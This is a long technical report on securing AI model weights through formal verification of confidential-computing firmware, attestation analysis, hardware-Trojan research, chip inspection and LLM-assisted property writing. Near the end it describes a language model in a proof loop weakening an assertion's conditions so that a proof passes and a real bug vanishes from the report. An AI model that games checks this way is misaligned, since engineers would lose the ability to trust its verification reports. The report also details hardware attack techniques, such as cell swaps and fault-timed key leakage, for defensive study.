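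Non-interference was too strict for this system because the hypervisor may take back a Realm's memory without the Realm's permission and overwrite it. Integrity still holds, because the Realm's next access to that address fails instead of returning altered data. Li and colleagues therefore compared the real machine with an ideal one, similar to the approach used for the verified HSMs. In the ideal machine, nothing else can reach a Realm's memory and registers. Six rules list the exceptions, such as the data that the host loads before the Realm starts and the registers in which the Realm passes requests to the hypervisor. The proof shows that every read returns the same data in both machines.

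For memory, the argument depends on keeping exact track of who uses each granule. In simplified notation, let h and h′ be granules that hold Realm data, and let owner(h) be the pair (R, a) if Realm R uses h at address a. Two conditions have to hold after every step:

- If R's page tables map a to h, then owner(h) = (R, a).
- If owner(h) = owner(h′), then h = h′.

The condition on page tables prevents two Realms from sharing private memory, because h would need two different owners. The uniqueness condition prevents substitution. The prototype violated it by letting the hypervisor create two granules for the same address and have the RMM swap one for the other. If a Realm used that address to store a count of the data it had sent, a swap could restore an earlier count and so defeat an output limit.

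The proof also exposed other bugs:

- When the firmware returned control to the hypervisor, it did not clear certain registers, which could still hold a Realm's data.
- The firmware used a granule to exchange information with the hypervisor, but after the Realm had run, it did not check again that the granule still belonged to the normal world.
- Arm processors can reorder memory operations. One processor core could announce that a list was empty before it had finished clearing it, and another core could then reuse the list too early.
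- Some code checked limits incorrectly or released locks it did not hold.

Arm's developers confirmed the results and used them to improve the firmware. The reordering bug shows why the proof was difficult. Many cores can call the RMM at once, and it locks page tables one level at a time so that the cores can work in parallel. Li and colleagues proved that each operation still behaves as if it happened in a single step, even when the hardware reorders operations.

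The RMM had about 3,500 lines of C and assembly code, and the essential parts of the root monitor had about 800. The proof covers all of this code except about 600 lines of assembly that run at start-up. It also excludes the cryptographic library that the RMM uses for attestation. The definitions and proofs take up 20,600 lines.

Li and colleagues say a reader has to trust only about 200 of those lines, which define the ideal machine. That is a great advantage over a specification of several thousand lines, but the 200 lines don't include the 1,400-line model of the hardware. If a real processor behaves differently from that model, the theorem may not apply.

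### Arm's own method

Arm also verified CCA during product development, as Fox, Stockwell and colleagues describe in *A Verification Methodology for the Arm® Confidential Computing Architecture* (2023). They applied theorem proving, model checking and tests designed to expose concurrency errors to the specification and a prototype of the RMM. Arm's product teams adopted the methods while the design was still changing. Fox and colleagues believed that no other commercially viable confidential computing system had undergone such thorough formal analysis.

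*Verification of the Realm Management Monitor ABI* (Vafeiadi Bila, 2024) addresses whether the specification makes sense, one of two questions that the method separates. For each command, the published specification lists the conditions under which it fails or succeeds and the parts of the state it may change. Arm's engineers translated these conditions by hand into HOL4, a theorem prover, which helped them find ambiguous passages. They then proved an invariant, part of which resembles the ownership conditions above. It states that each piece of data within a Realm's protected range appears at only one address and that only its owner can reach it.

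The engineers also wrote an executable version of the specification and proved that it meets the written conditions for 22 commands. This let them take a Realm from creation to destruction and check that a useful sequence of commands was possible. Checking an invariant alone would not show whether the specification was too strict for any Realm to start.

Arm also checks whether the C code follows the specification, using CBMC, a bounded model checker for C. A small test program assumes a command's starting conditions, runs the real code with unknown inputs, and checks the required results. CBMC examines all inputs, but it follows loops only up to a fixed number of repetitions. For code that runs on several cores, Fox and colleagues relied partly on testing, so Li and colleagues' proof offers stronger evidence about concurrency.

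*Verifying Arm® RMM with ESBMC* describes how the model checker ESBMC reproduced the failures reported by CBMC, the checker Arm had used, and detected 23 new violations in the RMM code. ESBMC's developers also found and reported inconsistent results from CBMC. Such violations are not necessarily exploitable, but the results are a reason to run more than one checker on code that protects secrets.

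The firmware has also grown since the first proofs. Vafeiadi Bila lists 19 new commands for assigning devices to a Realm and nine for dividing a Realm into isolated parts, together more than the 22 commands in the theorem about the executable specification. Release notes for the open-source firmware, *Realm Management Monitor*, report support for device assignment and new CBMC checks for the commands that divide a Realm. Columbia Engineering's *New Computing Architecture Protects Sensitive Private Data* says that engineers must adapt a proof whenever the software changes, and that the researchers were working on faster ways to do so.

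A Realm needs device assignment to use an accelerator directly. Li and colleagues left this feature to future hardware, so their 2022 proof does not cover the path that model weights would take to the accelerator.

### What is known about the silicon

Both efforts assume that the processor checks the granule table correctly on every access. A proof of the circuits would have to show that no cache, attached device or debug port can bypass that check. Arm's engineers described in 2016 how they use model checking to compare the RTL of their processors with the instruction set, but Arm does not appear to have published a proof that a CCA processor enforces the table in every case. The published theorems also do not cover timing, since Li and colleagues left side channels out of scope.

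Independent tests could have supplied some of the missing evidence, but chips with CCA were slow to arrive. Li and colleagues ran their prototype on a software model of the processor and measured its speed on an older board without the new protections. Most workloads on that board ran less than 8 percent slower than in ordinary virtual machines, and the worst affected ran 18 percent slower. Hwang and Paek's *A Comparative Study of Arm TrustZone and CCA* (2025) still listed the lack of commercial CCA hardware as a major limit on research.

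### Flaws in Intel's and AMD's attestation

Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP also isolate virtual machines, but in 2022 Li and colleagues described both as dependent on complex, unverified microcode and firmware. Outside researchers have used the manufacturers' documents to study a smaller part of these systems, the attestation protocols. They model cryptography as perfect, so nobody can forge a signature or decrypt a message without the key. The modeled attacker can intercept, repeat and recombine messages, and a tool searches for a sequence of these actions that violates a stated property.

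*Formal Specification and Verification of Architecturally-defined Attestation Mechanisms in Arm CCA and Intel TDX* (Sardar, 2024) covers the start-up phase as well as the exchange of messages. For TDX, this revealed violations of integrity, freshness and secrecy if an owner trusts only the components that Intel had listed as necessary, so the security of TDX attestation depends on more components than Intel listed. An analysis of the message exchange alone had missed these violations.

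*Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP Software Interface* (Paradžik, Derek and Horvat, 2024) describes a different weakness. The messages that a protected virtual machine exchanges with AMD's security processor are not tied to one physical machine. The researchers show several ways to exploit this, one of which compromises the integrity of attestation reports. They propose small changes that would let outsiders detect when a virtual machine has moved to a vulnerable platform.

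Either kind of flaw could cause a correct key server to release the weights' key to the wrong machine. These analyses cover only the protocols' design, and an implementation could contain further mistakes.

### Isolation on accelerators

An accelerator is separate from the processor, so the isolated environment has to extend to it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe several arrangements, which differ in where the weights are unencrypted.

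| Arrangement | Where the weights are readable | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The accelerator obtains the key and decrypts the weights itself | Accelerator only | Programs on the CPU only forward encrypted data |
| An isolated environment on the CPU decrypts the weights and re-encrypts them for the accelerator | CPU and accelerator | A flaw in either environment can expose the weights |
| An isolated environment on the CPU controls an accelerator without its own protection | CPU, accelerator and the connection between them | The data cross the connection unencrypted |

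According to the SL5 Task Force's draft standard, the isolation in NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs depends on a protected environment on the CPU. An owner of weights therefore has to trust the isolation built by the CPU maker (Intel, AMD or another) as well as NVIDIA's, and the flaws in CPU attestation can also weaken the GPU's protection.

The draft cites Ascend-CC as an alternative, a research design for Huawei's Ascend accelerators that does not require trusting the host. The owner encrypts the model's weights and the small programs that perform its calculations. The host allocates memory on the accelerator and then hands over control of it, so the host's software can no longer access it. The accelerator decrypts the contents, attests to the task it is about to run, and encrypts the results before they leave. Tests with the Llama 2 and Llama 3 language models reportedly showed little loss of speed.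 The design removes the CPU's environment from the trusted computing base, but security then depends entirely on the accelerator's own hardware and firmware.

There is little public evidence about the formal verification of AI accelerators. NVIDIA has described writing some of its security firmware in SPARK, a restricted form of the Ada programming language whose tools can prove the absence of errors such as writing past the end of a buffer. Attackers commonly use such errors to take over firmware, but proving their absence does not show that the firmware enforces the right rules. Neither NVIDIA nor any other large accelerator maker appears to have published a proof that the circuits that isolate memory work correctly. The companies may have such proofs internally, but buyers cannot examine them.

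A proof of isolation would have to show that no request from outside the protected area can return data from inside it. It would not have to cover the accelerator's arithmetic, which model checkers handle badly. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list several routes to the data that such a proof would need to cover, including reads by the CPU, re-enabled debugging features, and extra programs loaded onto the accelerator. Checking each route would involve addresses, permissions and settings, much like checking Arm's granule table. Large models run on many accelerators at once, and the connections between them would need a separate argument. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave those connections out of their design.

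### Attackers with access to the machine

In 2025 researchers published physical attacks that defeated several commercial confidential computing systems, including ones from Intel and AMD, by targeting the connection between a server's processor and its memory. Some of the attacks also let an attacker forge attestations.

Intel and AMD replied that such attacks fall outside the threat models of their products. The SL5 draft likewise notes that commercial threat models exclude physical attack. The attacks did not refute any of the proofs described here, because Li and colleagues assume an attacker without physical access and explicitly exclude memory probing, and the attestation analyses assume that the signing keys remain secret.

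Memory encryption alone is weak evidence of physical security, because the systems defeated in 2025 also encrypted their memory. *RealmEye* (2026), which considers running language models inside Realms, states that CCA's memory encryption prevents attackers with physical access from recovering data, but no published proof supports that claim.

Commercial products thus do not claim to meet RAND's requirement that the isolated environment resist physical attacks. An organisation that uses them at SL4 or SL5 has to supply the missing protection with guards, tamper detection and control over who services the machines. This is feasible in its own building, but in a rented data centre the people with physical access work for the provider, and confidential computing was meant to remove the need to trust the provider.

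## From the verified design to the manufactured chip

Guards and tamper detection in a data centre protect a chip only once it arrives. By then its design has passed through several programs, at least one factory and usually several companies. The proofs about the RTL are still valid, but the chip may not match the RTL.

### Where a chip can depart from its design

Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, divide a chip's life into eight stages, from concept to end of life. They conclude that an attacker can insert a Trojan circuit in only three of them: design, the integration of blocks from different suppliers, and manufacturing. In later stages, an attacker can still copy keys or swap chips, for example.

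| Step | What can go wrong | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party blocks | A supplier hides a function in a block | A proof about the block, if its code is available |
| Synthesis | A faulty or compromised program changes the logic | Equivalence check of RTL and netlist |
| Layout | A program or an intruder changes gates or wires | Equivalence check of the final netlist, comparison of layout and netlist |
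| Masks and fabrication | Someone alters the layout file, the masks or the process | Tests and physical inspection |
| Packaging and testing | Someone adds a component or skips tests | Repeated tests, X-rays |
| Loading of keys | Someone copies the device's secrets | Supervision and audits |
| Delivery | Someone swaps the chip or alters the circuit board | Attestation and inspection on arrival |

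Engineers extend the proof to the final layout file by repeating equivalence checks after each program that changes the gates and by comparing the layout with the netlist. Once the file has gone to the factory, only tests and measurements can show what the factory built.

Even before that point, the equivalence check has gaps. Engineers usually link a chip's registers into long chains so that the factory can read and set them during tests. The original RTL has no test mode, so the check normally assumes that test mode is off. A design can therefore pass even if anyone who turns on test mode can read a key from the registers. Engineers need a separate proof that nobody can enter test mode while the chip holds secrets.

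Third-party blocks are another gap. If a supplier delivers a block as a finished layout, the checker compares only the signals at its edges. Buyers who receive a netlist can search it for suspicious structures, but not reliably. Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (*Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs*, 2025) generated Trojan-like patterns in industrial-scale netlists, and the current machine-learning detectors they tried failed to find them.

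Rekhi and colleagues consider a malicious designer more dangerous than a malicious manufacturer, because the designer knows which input combinations are rare enough to hide a trigger. On their scale, a conspiracy of designer, integrator and manufacturer scores 10. Without the manufacturer it scores 8, and without the designer it scores 6. The scores rank threats by judgement and do not measure the distance between them. The ranking suggests that formal verification addresses the more dangerous of these attackers, although it does nothing to stop the manufacturer. A hidden function in the RTL violates a complete specification however rare its trigger, so an attempted proof will fail.

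### Trojans that appear after the proof

Most hardware Trojans in the research literature combine a trigger, which waits for a rare event, with a payload, which leaks data or disables a protection. Researchers have shown several ways to add them after the RTL is complete:

- **Added logic.** An attacker places extra gates in unused space on the chip. EEJournal reports that researchers at Tallinn University of Technology proved that someone can introduce a Trojan into the masks.
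- **Altered transistors.** An attacker changes the doping, the impurities that determine how a transistor behaves, and leaves every shape in the layout as it was. Huang (2023), in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, notes that most forms of inspection, including ordinary electron microscopy, miss such changes.
- **Analog triggers.** A small component gathers electric charge each time some event recurs and acts once the charge is high enough. It needs far fewer parts than a digital counter.

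After any of these changes, the theorem still holds for the verified design, but the manufactured chip is a different circuit. In the rate limiter described earlier, one altered constant could raise the chip's cap without affecting the proof of n ≤ B. The RTL model cannot even represent the slowly growing charge that an analog trigger relies on.

Tests on the finished chip would probably reveal a permanently raised cap, because someone would try to exceed it, but they would probably miss a cap that rises only after a rare sequence of inputs.

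### Whether states have done this

The public evidence that states have altered chips during manufacture is very weak. Tech Design Forums' *Hardware trojan attacks and countermeasures*, an undated trade article, reports that no publicly disclosed Trojan is known to have been deployed without the chip designer's knowledge. The known cases are backdoors that designers built in deliberately and that others later discovered.

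There is much better evidence for interception in transit. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden and published in 2014 describe how the NSA diverted shipments of network equipment, installed implants and sent the equipment on. A better-known but still unproven allegation came from Bloomberg, which reported in 2018 that Chinese spies had hidden tiny chips on Supermicro server boards. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied it, and nobody has publicly produced such a board. Even that report concerned components added to a board, not changes inside a chip.

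The lack of known cases is only modestly reassuring, because few buyers inspect their chips closely enough to find a Trojan, and a state that had placed one would keep it secret. But a state that can intercept a delivery or bribe an administrator has easier options than sabotaging a factory. Given the research, a manufacturing attack is plausible for an OC5 operation with years to prepare, but public information does not allow a useful estimate of its probability.

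Circuit boards also need checking. The research institute IHP showed Germany's cybersecurity agency where an attacker could manipulate a laptop's main board. Such changes are invisible to the naked eye, according to the science news service idw. Labels can't replace inspection. When Huang opened memory cards sold under the same brand and capacity, he found a wide variety of chips inside.

### Four chips under the electron microscope

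*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) tested how well inspection can find small changes. It used four real chips made with 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometre (nm) processes, where a smaller number means finer features. A red team made ten changes per chip, and a blue team had to find them without knowing where they were.

Since nobody could alter the finished chips, the red team altered the design files. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains that this produces the same kind of mismatch between file and chip. The team changed standard cells, the small prefabricated layouts from which designers assemble logic. In four places per chip, the altered file showed empty filler where the real chip had a logic cell, as if someone had added a cell to the chip. In six places, it named a different logic cell from the one on the chip, as if someone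 had replaced the original.

The blue team milled and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip until the lowest layer was visible, then took thousands of pictures with a scanning electron microscope. Software stitched the pictures together, aligned them with the design file and cut out each cell. To find added cells, it looked for vias, the vertical metal connections that appear as bright dots, in places where the file showed filler. To find replaced cells, it compared each cell with a reference picture of the type named in the file.

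| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells on the chip | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area examined | 2.09 mm² | 1.85 mm² | 1.05 mm² | 0.96 mm² |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms, added cells | 0 | 0 | 4 | 17 |
| False alarms, replaced cells | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |
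| Imaging time | 34 hours | 23 hours | 53 hours | 36 hours |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes and raised 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells, few enough alarms for an analyst to check by eye. Dust and debris obscured 161 cells. Puschner and colleagues expected that better microscopes and algorithms would also find the three missed replacements.

That expectation was only partly right, because the red team had chosen its positions at random, while a real attacker would choose cells that look alike. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reexamined the same images to find out how many such cells exist. They averaged up to 50 pictures of each cell type to suppress noise, then compared the via positions in every pair of types with the same width but different functions.

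The 28 nm process had five pairs of cells with identical via patterns, the 90 nm and 40 nm processes had one each, and the closest pair at 65 nm was almost identical. In most of these pairs, one cell computes the opposite of the other. The mean similarity between cells was about 0.36 in the three older processes and 0.5 at 28 nm, where 1 means identical. Because the averaging had removed most of the noise, Dorschel and colleagues attribute the difference to the cells themselves. A sharper image of the same layer would not distinguish two cells whose vias are in the same places.

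To show what an attacker could do with such pairs, the researchers prepared two complete layouts of Ibex, the processor core in OpenTitan. Swapping three cells in the 65 nm version and two in the 28 nm version made the core treat every program as fully privileged. The proof that Ibex follows its instruction set would not have revealed the swaps. They did not manufacture these designs, and they acknowledge that the fault would become obvious once a program without permission tried to use a protected resource. A Trojan that waits for a trigger would need many more changes.

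Their comparison method found all 24 replacements in the original experiment, including the three that Puschner and colleagues had missed, and reduced the false alarms at 28 nm from 343 to 91. At 65 nm it raised more than 5,000 false alarms because it misclassified bright flaws in the images as vias, so they recommend combining it with the older method. Neither method reliably detects swaps between identical patterns.

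Designers can largely avoid that problem. Dorschel and colleagues set the synthesis software to avoid the nine cell types in the five identical 28 nm pairs, which increased the chip's area by only 0.013 percent and its power use by 0.022 percent. An attacker could still insert one of the banned cells, but it would no longer resemble any cell that belonged in the design. This measure protects against swaps of standard cells but not against altered doping.

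### The scale of an AI accelerator

Current AI accelerators use processes of about 5 nm and below, which neither study covers. Dorschel and colleagues expect cells to become even more alike as features shrink, but they base this on a single 28 nm process.

Size is also a problem. The 28 nm chip took about 37 hours of imaging per square millimetre. At that rate, one microscope would need about 30,000 hours, or 3.4 years, to image an 800 mm² accelerator. Several faster microscopes could shorten this, but finer features also require more detailed images. If the improved method's false-alarm rate stayed the same as at 28 nm, a chip with a billion cells would produce about 62,000 false alarms.

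The inspection also destroys the chip, so it provides direct evidence only about chips that can no longer be used. One sample is enough to check for altered masks, because they affect every chip made from them. Checking for chips swapped during delivery raises the sampling problem described earlier and is much more expensive. If one chip in 1,000 is a substitute, a buyer would have to destroy about 3,000 chips from a very large supply to have a 95 percent chance of including a substitute.

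### Inspection with infrared light

A buyer can examine some chips without destroying them. Silicon becomes transparent to infrared light at wavelengths of about 1,000 to 1,100 nm, where ordinary camera sensors still respond a little. Huang removed the infrared filter from a digital camera, shone infrared light through the back of chips already mounted on a circuit board, and photographed the reflections from the lowest metal layer. Because the owner can do this at home, nobody can swap the chip between inspection and use.

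The resolution is about one micrometre, and a typical logic gate in a 28 nm process is only 0.8 micrometres tall, so the method shows large blocks, such as memories and data converters, but not individual gates. A 2026 post on Huang's blog, bunniestudios, explains that this is still enough to check for hidden memory, which could survive a command to erase all known memory. Even the smallest memory block is much larger than the finest detail in an infrared image, so the owner can rule out any extra ones.

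For smaller changes, Huang proposes combining infrared images with a self-test built into the chip. A Trojan could be designed to fake the correct test result, but if the test depends on enough stored data, the circuit needed to fake it becomes large enough to show up in the images. He estimates, from a rough calculation rather than an experiment, that a few bits of data would be enough at 28 nm and that finer processes would need more.

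Chip makers have to plan for infrared inspection. According to slides from Huang's 2024 talk at the hacker conference 38C3, the back of the chip must be exposed, without paint or film, and the silicon must be only lightly doped, since heavier doping scatters the light. His Baochip-1x meets these conditions. Open Source For You's *Verifiable Silicon Debuts at Scale* describes it as the first production-ready chip designed specifically for non-destructive verification, and reports that it will appear in the badges of the DEF CON 34 conference.

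Infrared light could reveal an unexpected memory block in an accelerator, but not a few altered gates among billions. Some of the newest manufacturing processes also run power lines across the back of the chip, which would block the view.

### What each remedy leaves to trust

No remedy removes the need for trust entirely. Each costs something and moves the trust to a different place.

| Remedy | Main cost | What the buyer still has to trust |
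|---|---|---|
| Trusted foundry | Years of preparation, few processes to choose from | The foundry's staff, the design, delivery |
| Older process for small security chips | A separate chip, lower speed | The factory, unless someone inspects samples |
| Destroying samples | Microscope time and the chips themselves | That the samples represent the rest and the images show the change |
| Two suppliers in series | A second device and some delay | That no attacker controls both |
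| Recomputing and cross-checking | At least twice the computation | The comparison, the wiring and the shielding |

A trusted foundry is a factory that a government has vetted. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, estimates that securing the supply chain of a complex chip takes years and expensive infrastructure, even if only one country has to trust the result. A government can also lose its trusted foundry for commercial reasons. The United States long relied on IBM as a trusted foundry, but in 2015 IBM transferred its factories to GlobalFoundries, then owned by an Abu Dhabi investment fund.

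An older process suits the small devices for which researchers have completed proofs. The verified certificate signer, for example, runs at 100 MHz and does not need the latest transistors. At 90 or 65 nm, Puschner and colleagues found every change with only 12 to 16 hours of imaging per square millimetre, so a laboratory could examine a small chip within days. Making a separate chip is still expensive. Huang wrote on the forum Hacker News (2026) that the masks alone for a chip like his cost several million dollars, and that a new design typically costs tens of millions once tools and staff are included. A large AI company could afford that and use the same design in every facility.

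For connections between facilities, Thiergart and colleagues require two encryption devices in series from different suppliers, which the NSA calls the "Rule of Two". If either device secretly passes data through unencrypted, the other still encrypts it. A sabotaged first device could still leak information through the timing of its packets unless the second sends at a constant rate. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether even several such devices can secure a long-distance link against a state.

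The same arrangement works for output limiters, because two in series keep the total output within the cap as long as one of them works. The arrangement does not work for accelerators, because each one that holds readable weights could leak them alone. As with RAND's eight layers, a shared part undermines the arrangement, and two suppliers may well use the same foundry, design software or third-party block.

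Cankaya goes further and avoids trusting any single chip. His design would let rival states check each other's use of AI without exposing secrets such as model weights. Each side has its own computer. Both computers receive the same data, and a result leaves the secure area only if their outputs match. Optical splitters copy each message so that each side can see exactly what the other's device sends. A splitter can be as simple as two glass fibres fused together, which an inspector can check under a microscope. Cankaya advises against trying to build accelerators that rival states would both trust.

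An AI company could use this approach for its key server. Two verified HSMs from different supply chains would each compute the response to a request, and a comparison circuit would release the response only if the two matched. The computation would have to be deterministic, as Parfait already requires, and the comparison circuit is small enough to verify and inspect.

However, a sabotaged chip can still leak information through deliberate disagreements. Cankaya counts one bit per deliberate fault and proposes limiting how many the two sides tolerate. The timing of a fault can carry more. If a chip can spoil any one of a million responses, which one it spoils conveys about 20 bits, so 13 such faults could reveal a 256-bit key. The limit for a key server should therefore be very low, with an investigation after each disagreement. The chips also need shielding, because one that holds the key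 could transmit it by radio without affecting any result.

Cross-checking a model's answers in the same way would be far more expensive, because it requires a second set of accelerators and arithmetic that gives identical results on both. To reduce the cost, Cankaya recomputes only a random sample of the work afterwards. This can expose a state that repeatedly breaks an agreement, but it can't protect weights that have already left in an unchecked answer.

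## What verification costs, and how far AI reduces the cost

A proof is harder to price than a second set of accelerators for cross-checking answers, because most of its cost is the time of a few specialists, and companies seldom publish how much time they spent. Intel has published figures for one large project, in which its engineers replaced most testing of a processor component with proof.

### Twenty person-years at Intel

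The component was the execution cluster of the Core i7, which performs the processor's calculations. *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine* (Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, 2009) reports that the cluster carries out more than 2,700 microinstructions, the elementary steps that make up a program's instructions. A cluster of this kind usually has a few hundred thousand lines of RTL. Five to eight people worked on the proofs at any one time, for a total of about 20 person-years.

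Intel still simulated the cluster early in the project and ran a moderate number of stress tests. It dropped coverage-driven testing, usually the main method, in which engineers list the situations they want to test and feed the design random inputs until most of them have occurred.

A new Intel processor took more than 500 engineers two to three years, or at least 1,000 person-years. The proofs took 20 person-years, at most 2 percent of that effort. The proof team was about as large as a normal testing team for a cluster, perhaps slightly larger. Assuming an engineer costs $350,000 a year, the proofs cost $7 million. The Pentium's division error had cost Intel $475 million.

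Three bugs in the cluster reached silicon, fewer than in any other cluster of the chip. Formal verification missed two more, but simulation of the whole chip caught them. Kaivola and colleagues trace three of the five to incorrect specifications and two to proofs they had not finished in time. In one case, the proof succeeded because the RTL and the formal specification matched, although both contained material from an earlier processor and lacked a change that the designers had intended.

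Simulation could not have checked everything the proofs covered. The simulated chip ran at two or three clock cycles per second and the real one at 2.66 billion, so all the simulation on a large server farm amounted to a few minutes of real operation. But Intel's proofs established only that the cluster computes the right results. They did not address timing leaks, and Meltdown later affected Intel processors of that generation.

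The best-known comparison in software is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. Its developers reported in 2009 that proving about 8,700 lines of C correct took about 20 person-years, 11 for the kernel's own proof and the rest for tools and libraries. Later proofs showed that the kernel keeps programs isolated from one another.

The two projects took about the same effort, although Intel's design was far larger. Intel had a decade of experience and reusable proofs, and it could verify most microinstructions separately. A kernel's functions share data structures, so a proof about one function must also show that the function doesn't damage what the others rely on. Existing tools matter just as much for small devices. Once Parfait's framework was in place, the password hasher took two hours.

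### Where the effort goes

Much of Intel's effort went into specifications. The engineers could start from the two-volume public description of the instruction set, but many internal microinstructions had no precise documentation. The public description also leaves some results undefined, even though a new chip often has to match its predecessors' results to remain compatible. The designers of a new security component may have no such description to start from. *Specifications Don't Exist* (2025), by Mike Dodds of the verification company Galois, is named after this obstacle.

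Invariants were the other large part of the work. The one for the cluster's control logic had about 800 parts, mainly because the design stops the clocks of idle circuits to save power. If every clock always ran, restrictions on the inputs would pass through the circuit automatically, cycle by cycle, but because some clocks may have stopped, engineers have to state and prove many of these restrictions separately. Kaivola and colleagues call finding such invariants "something of a black art". The designer of a small security chip could leave the clocks running, which would use more power but simplify the proof.

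When the state space grows too large for the automatic method, engineers have to do extra work. Intel's tool calculated with symbols in place of bits, as Knox does, and it handled most microinstructions directly. For multiplication and division, the engineers had to divide the calculation into stages, prove each stage correct and show that the stages fit together. For floating-point addition, they split the inputs into cases.

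Any change to a design can also invalidate earlier proofs. Intel reran a selection of its proofs each night and all of them each week, and the nightly runs caught most of the design errors. This worked only because the team had put significant effort into writing proofs that small changes would not break. Kaivola and colleagues found that this effort also made the work considerably easier to repeat on later processors.

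They also explain why managers often see proof as poor value. If a company tests a design thoroughly before verifying it, the tests find most of the bugs and get most of the credit. The few that remain occur in unusual cases that only a thorough and costly proof will cover. A company may reasonably accept those bugs in an ordinary product, but the same proof is worth more in a component that protects weights or keys.

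### Language models that write properties

*A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that verification of all kinds takes 60 to 70 percent of the cost and schedule of chip development. In a 2024 industry survey, the average project employed more than 14 verification engineers at its peak and about 12 designers.

Part of a verification engineer's work is writing assertions, which are properties in a formal notation that a tool can prove or can monitor during simulation. *LLM Assisted Verification Assertion Generation* (Mali and Karfa, 2026) reports that this stage takes substantial time and manual effort. A language model can draft an assertion from an English sentence, but if it is given only the sentence and the RTL, it often uses the wrong signal names or gets the timing wrong.

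ProofLoop, which Mashnoor, Kamali and Azar (2026) present in *From Language to Logic*, gives the model access to the tools an engineer would use:

1. A program divides the RTL into small pieces and stores them in a searchable database.
2. The model searches the database and queries a commercial formal tool, for example about which signals feed a register and how the register resets. It has up to six rounds for this.
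3. The model writes assertions, and the formal tool tries to prove them.
4. If an assertion fails, the model receives the error message or the counterexample and revises the assertion. It has up to three rounds of proof.

Mashnoor and colleagues tested this on 192 designs from FVEval, an older benchmark, with two fairly small language models.

| Model | Method | Free of syntax errors | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|
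| Qwen3.5-35B | Prompt only | 78.3% | 43.2% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | ProofLoop | 93.7% | 82.0% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | Prompt only | 65.8% | 31.1% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | ProofLoop | 85.5% | 53.3% |

In a separate test on 36 of the designs, the queries about circuit structure helped the larger model at least as much as the rounds of revision. Its score fell from 82.0 to 58.4 percent without the queries, and to 64.7 percent without the revisions.

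Such results go out of date quickly, as a comparison with FVEval's original scores shows. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, produced a provable property at the first attempt for 10 percent of the pipeline designs, which process data in successive stages. ProofLoop reached 41 percent with a much newer but small model, and 90 percent with five attempts. None of these figures measures what the strongest models of late 2026 can do.

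The model corrected 59 percent of syntax failures after seeing the tool's message, but it fully recovered only 20 of the 101 tasks in which the tool had disproved an assertion. Mashnoor and colleagues infer that fixing mistakes about timing requires a deeper understanding of how the hardware behaves.

The scores also have a basic limitation, because they count assertions that the tool could prove, and a provable assertion can still fail to express what the engineer meant. Zheng and colleagues likewise point out that, across the whole field, acceptance by a tool does not establish that the verification is correct.

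### Wrong proofs and wrong properties

A wrong proof does little harm if a program checks every step. For the limiter that tests n ≠ B, with B fixed at 100, proving that n never equals 105 requires an inductive invariant, and a language model can guess one. If the model suggests n ≤ 104, the checker rejects it because the circuit could go from 104 to 105. The checker also rejects n ≤ 99, because 99 leads to 100, but n ≤ 100 passes all the checks. Rejecting the two bad guesses takes a fraction of a second, and nobody has to trust the model. The same applies to long proofs in a theorem prover, provided that the model cannot change the theorem or add axioms.

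A wrong property gets no such protection. Suppose the specification is "once the quota is used up, no byte leaves until the window ends", and a model translates it as

n > B |-> !send

This is SystemVerilog notation for "in every cycle in which n exceeds B, no byte leaves". In the correct limiter with a fixed B, n stops at B, so the condition never occurs and the tool reports the property as proved. It would also prove the opposite, that a byte leaves whenever n exceeds B, because no reachable state violates either statement. Engineers call a property vacuous when it holds only because its condition never occurs.

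ProofLoop includes a check for this. The formal tool looks for a reachable state that satisfies the condition, here n > B, and flags the property if there is none. The check would catch the mistranslated property if the limiter is correct, but could miss it if the limiter is faulty. Suppose a designer writes the limiter's test as n ≤ B. With B = 100, the circuit still sends a byte when n is 100, so 101 bytes leave before the output stops, one more than the limit allows. The condition n > B now occurs and no byte leaves while it holds, so the property passes both the proof and the vacuity check. The right translation, n >= B |-> !send, holds for the correct circuit and fails for the faulty one.

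*Automated SVA Generation with LLMs* (2026) contributes a benchmark with a stricter test, which formally checks whether two properties are equivalent. This check would expose the difference between the two translations of the quota rule at n = B. The test is useful for measuring language models, but it requires a correct reference property. In a new design, someone would have to write that property first, which is the work the model was supposed to save.

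Automatic revision can also hide bugs. ProofLoop's model may change an assertion's conditions "to match observed behavior", which is sensible if the circuit is correct. Suppose the circuit is the limiter that tests n ≠ B, and the host can lower B during a window. The correct property, that no byte leaves while n ≥ B, fails, and the counterexample shows the host lowering B. The model could make the proof succeed by adding the condition "if B has not changed in this window", and the bug would disappear from the report. Engineers can avoid this by letting the model change the proof but not the property, and by treating every disproved property as a possible bug until a person has examined it.

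Added assumptions have the same effect. Intel's team turned the assumptions in its proofs into checks that ran during simulation of the whole chip, and these checks exposed many assumptions that were wrong or too restrictive. This helps less for a security chip, because ordinary tests rarely imitate a hostile host.

### How much AI could save

The saving from AI depends on how much of the work is proof. Suppose that a project takes 20 person-years, that writing and reviewing specifications takes 40 percent of that, or eight person-years, and that the rest is proof. If AI cuts the proof work by a factor of ten, the project takes 8 + 12/10 = 9.2 person-years, a little under half the original. Even if the proofs took no work at all, the project would still take eight person-years. The shares are invented, but the calculation shows why specifications will make up a growing part of the work.

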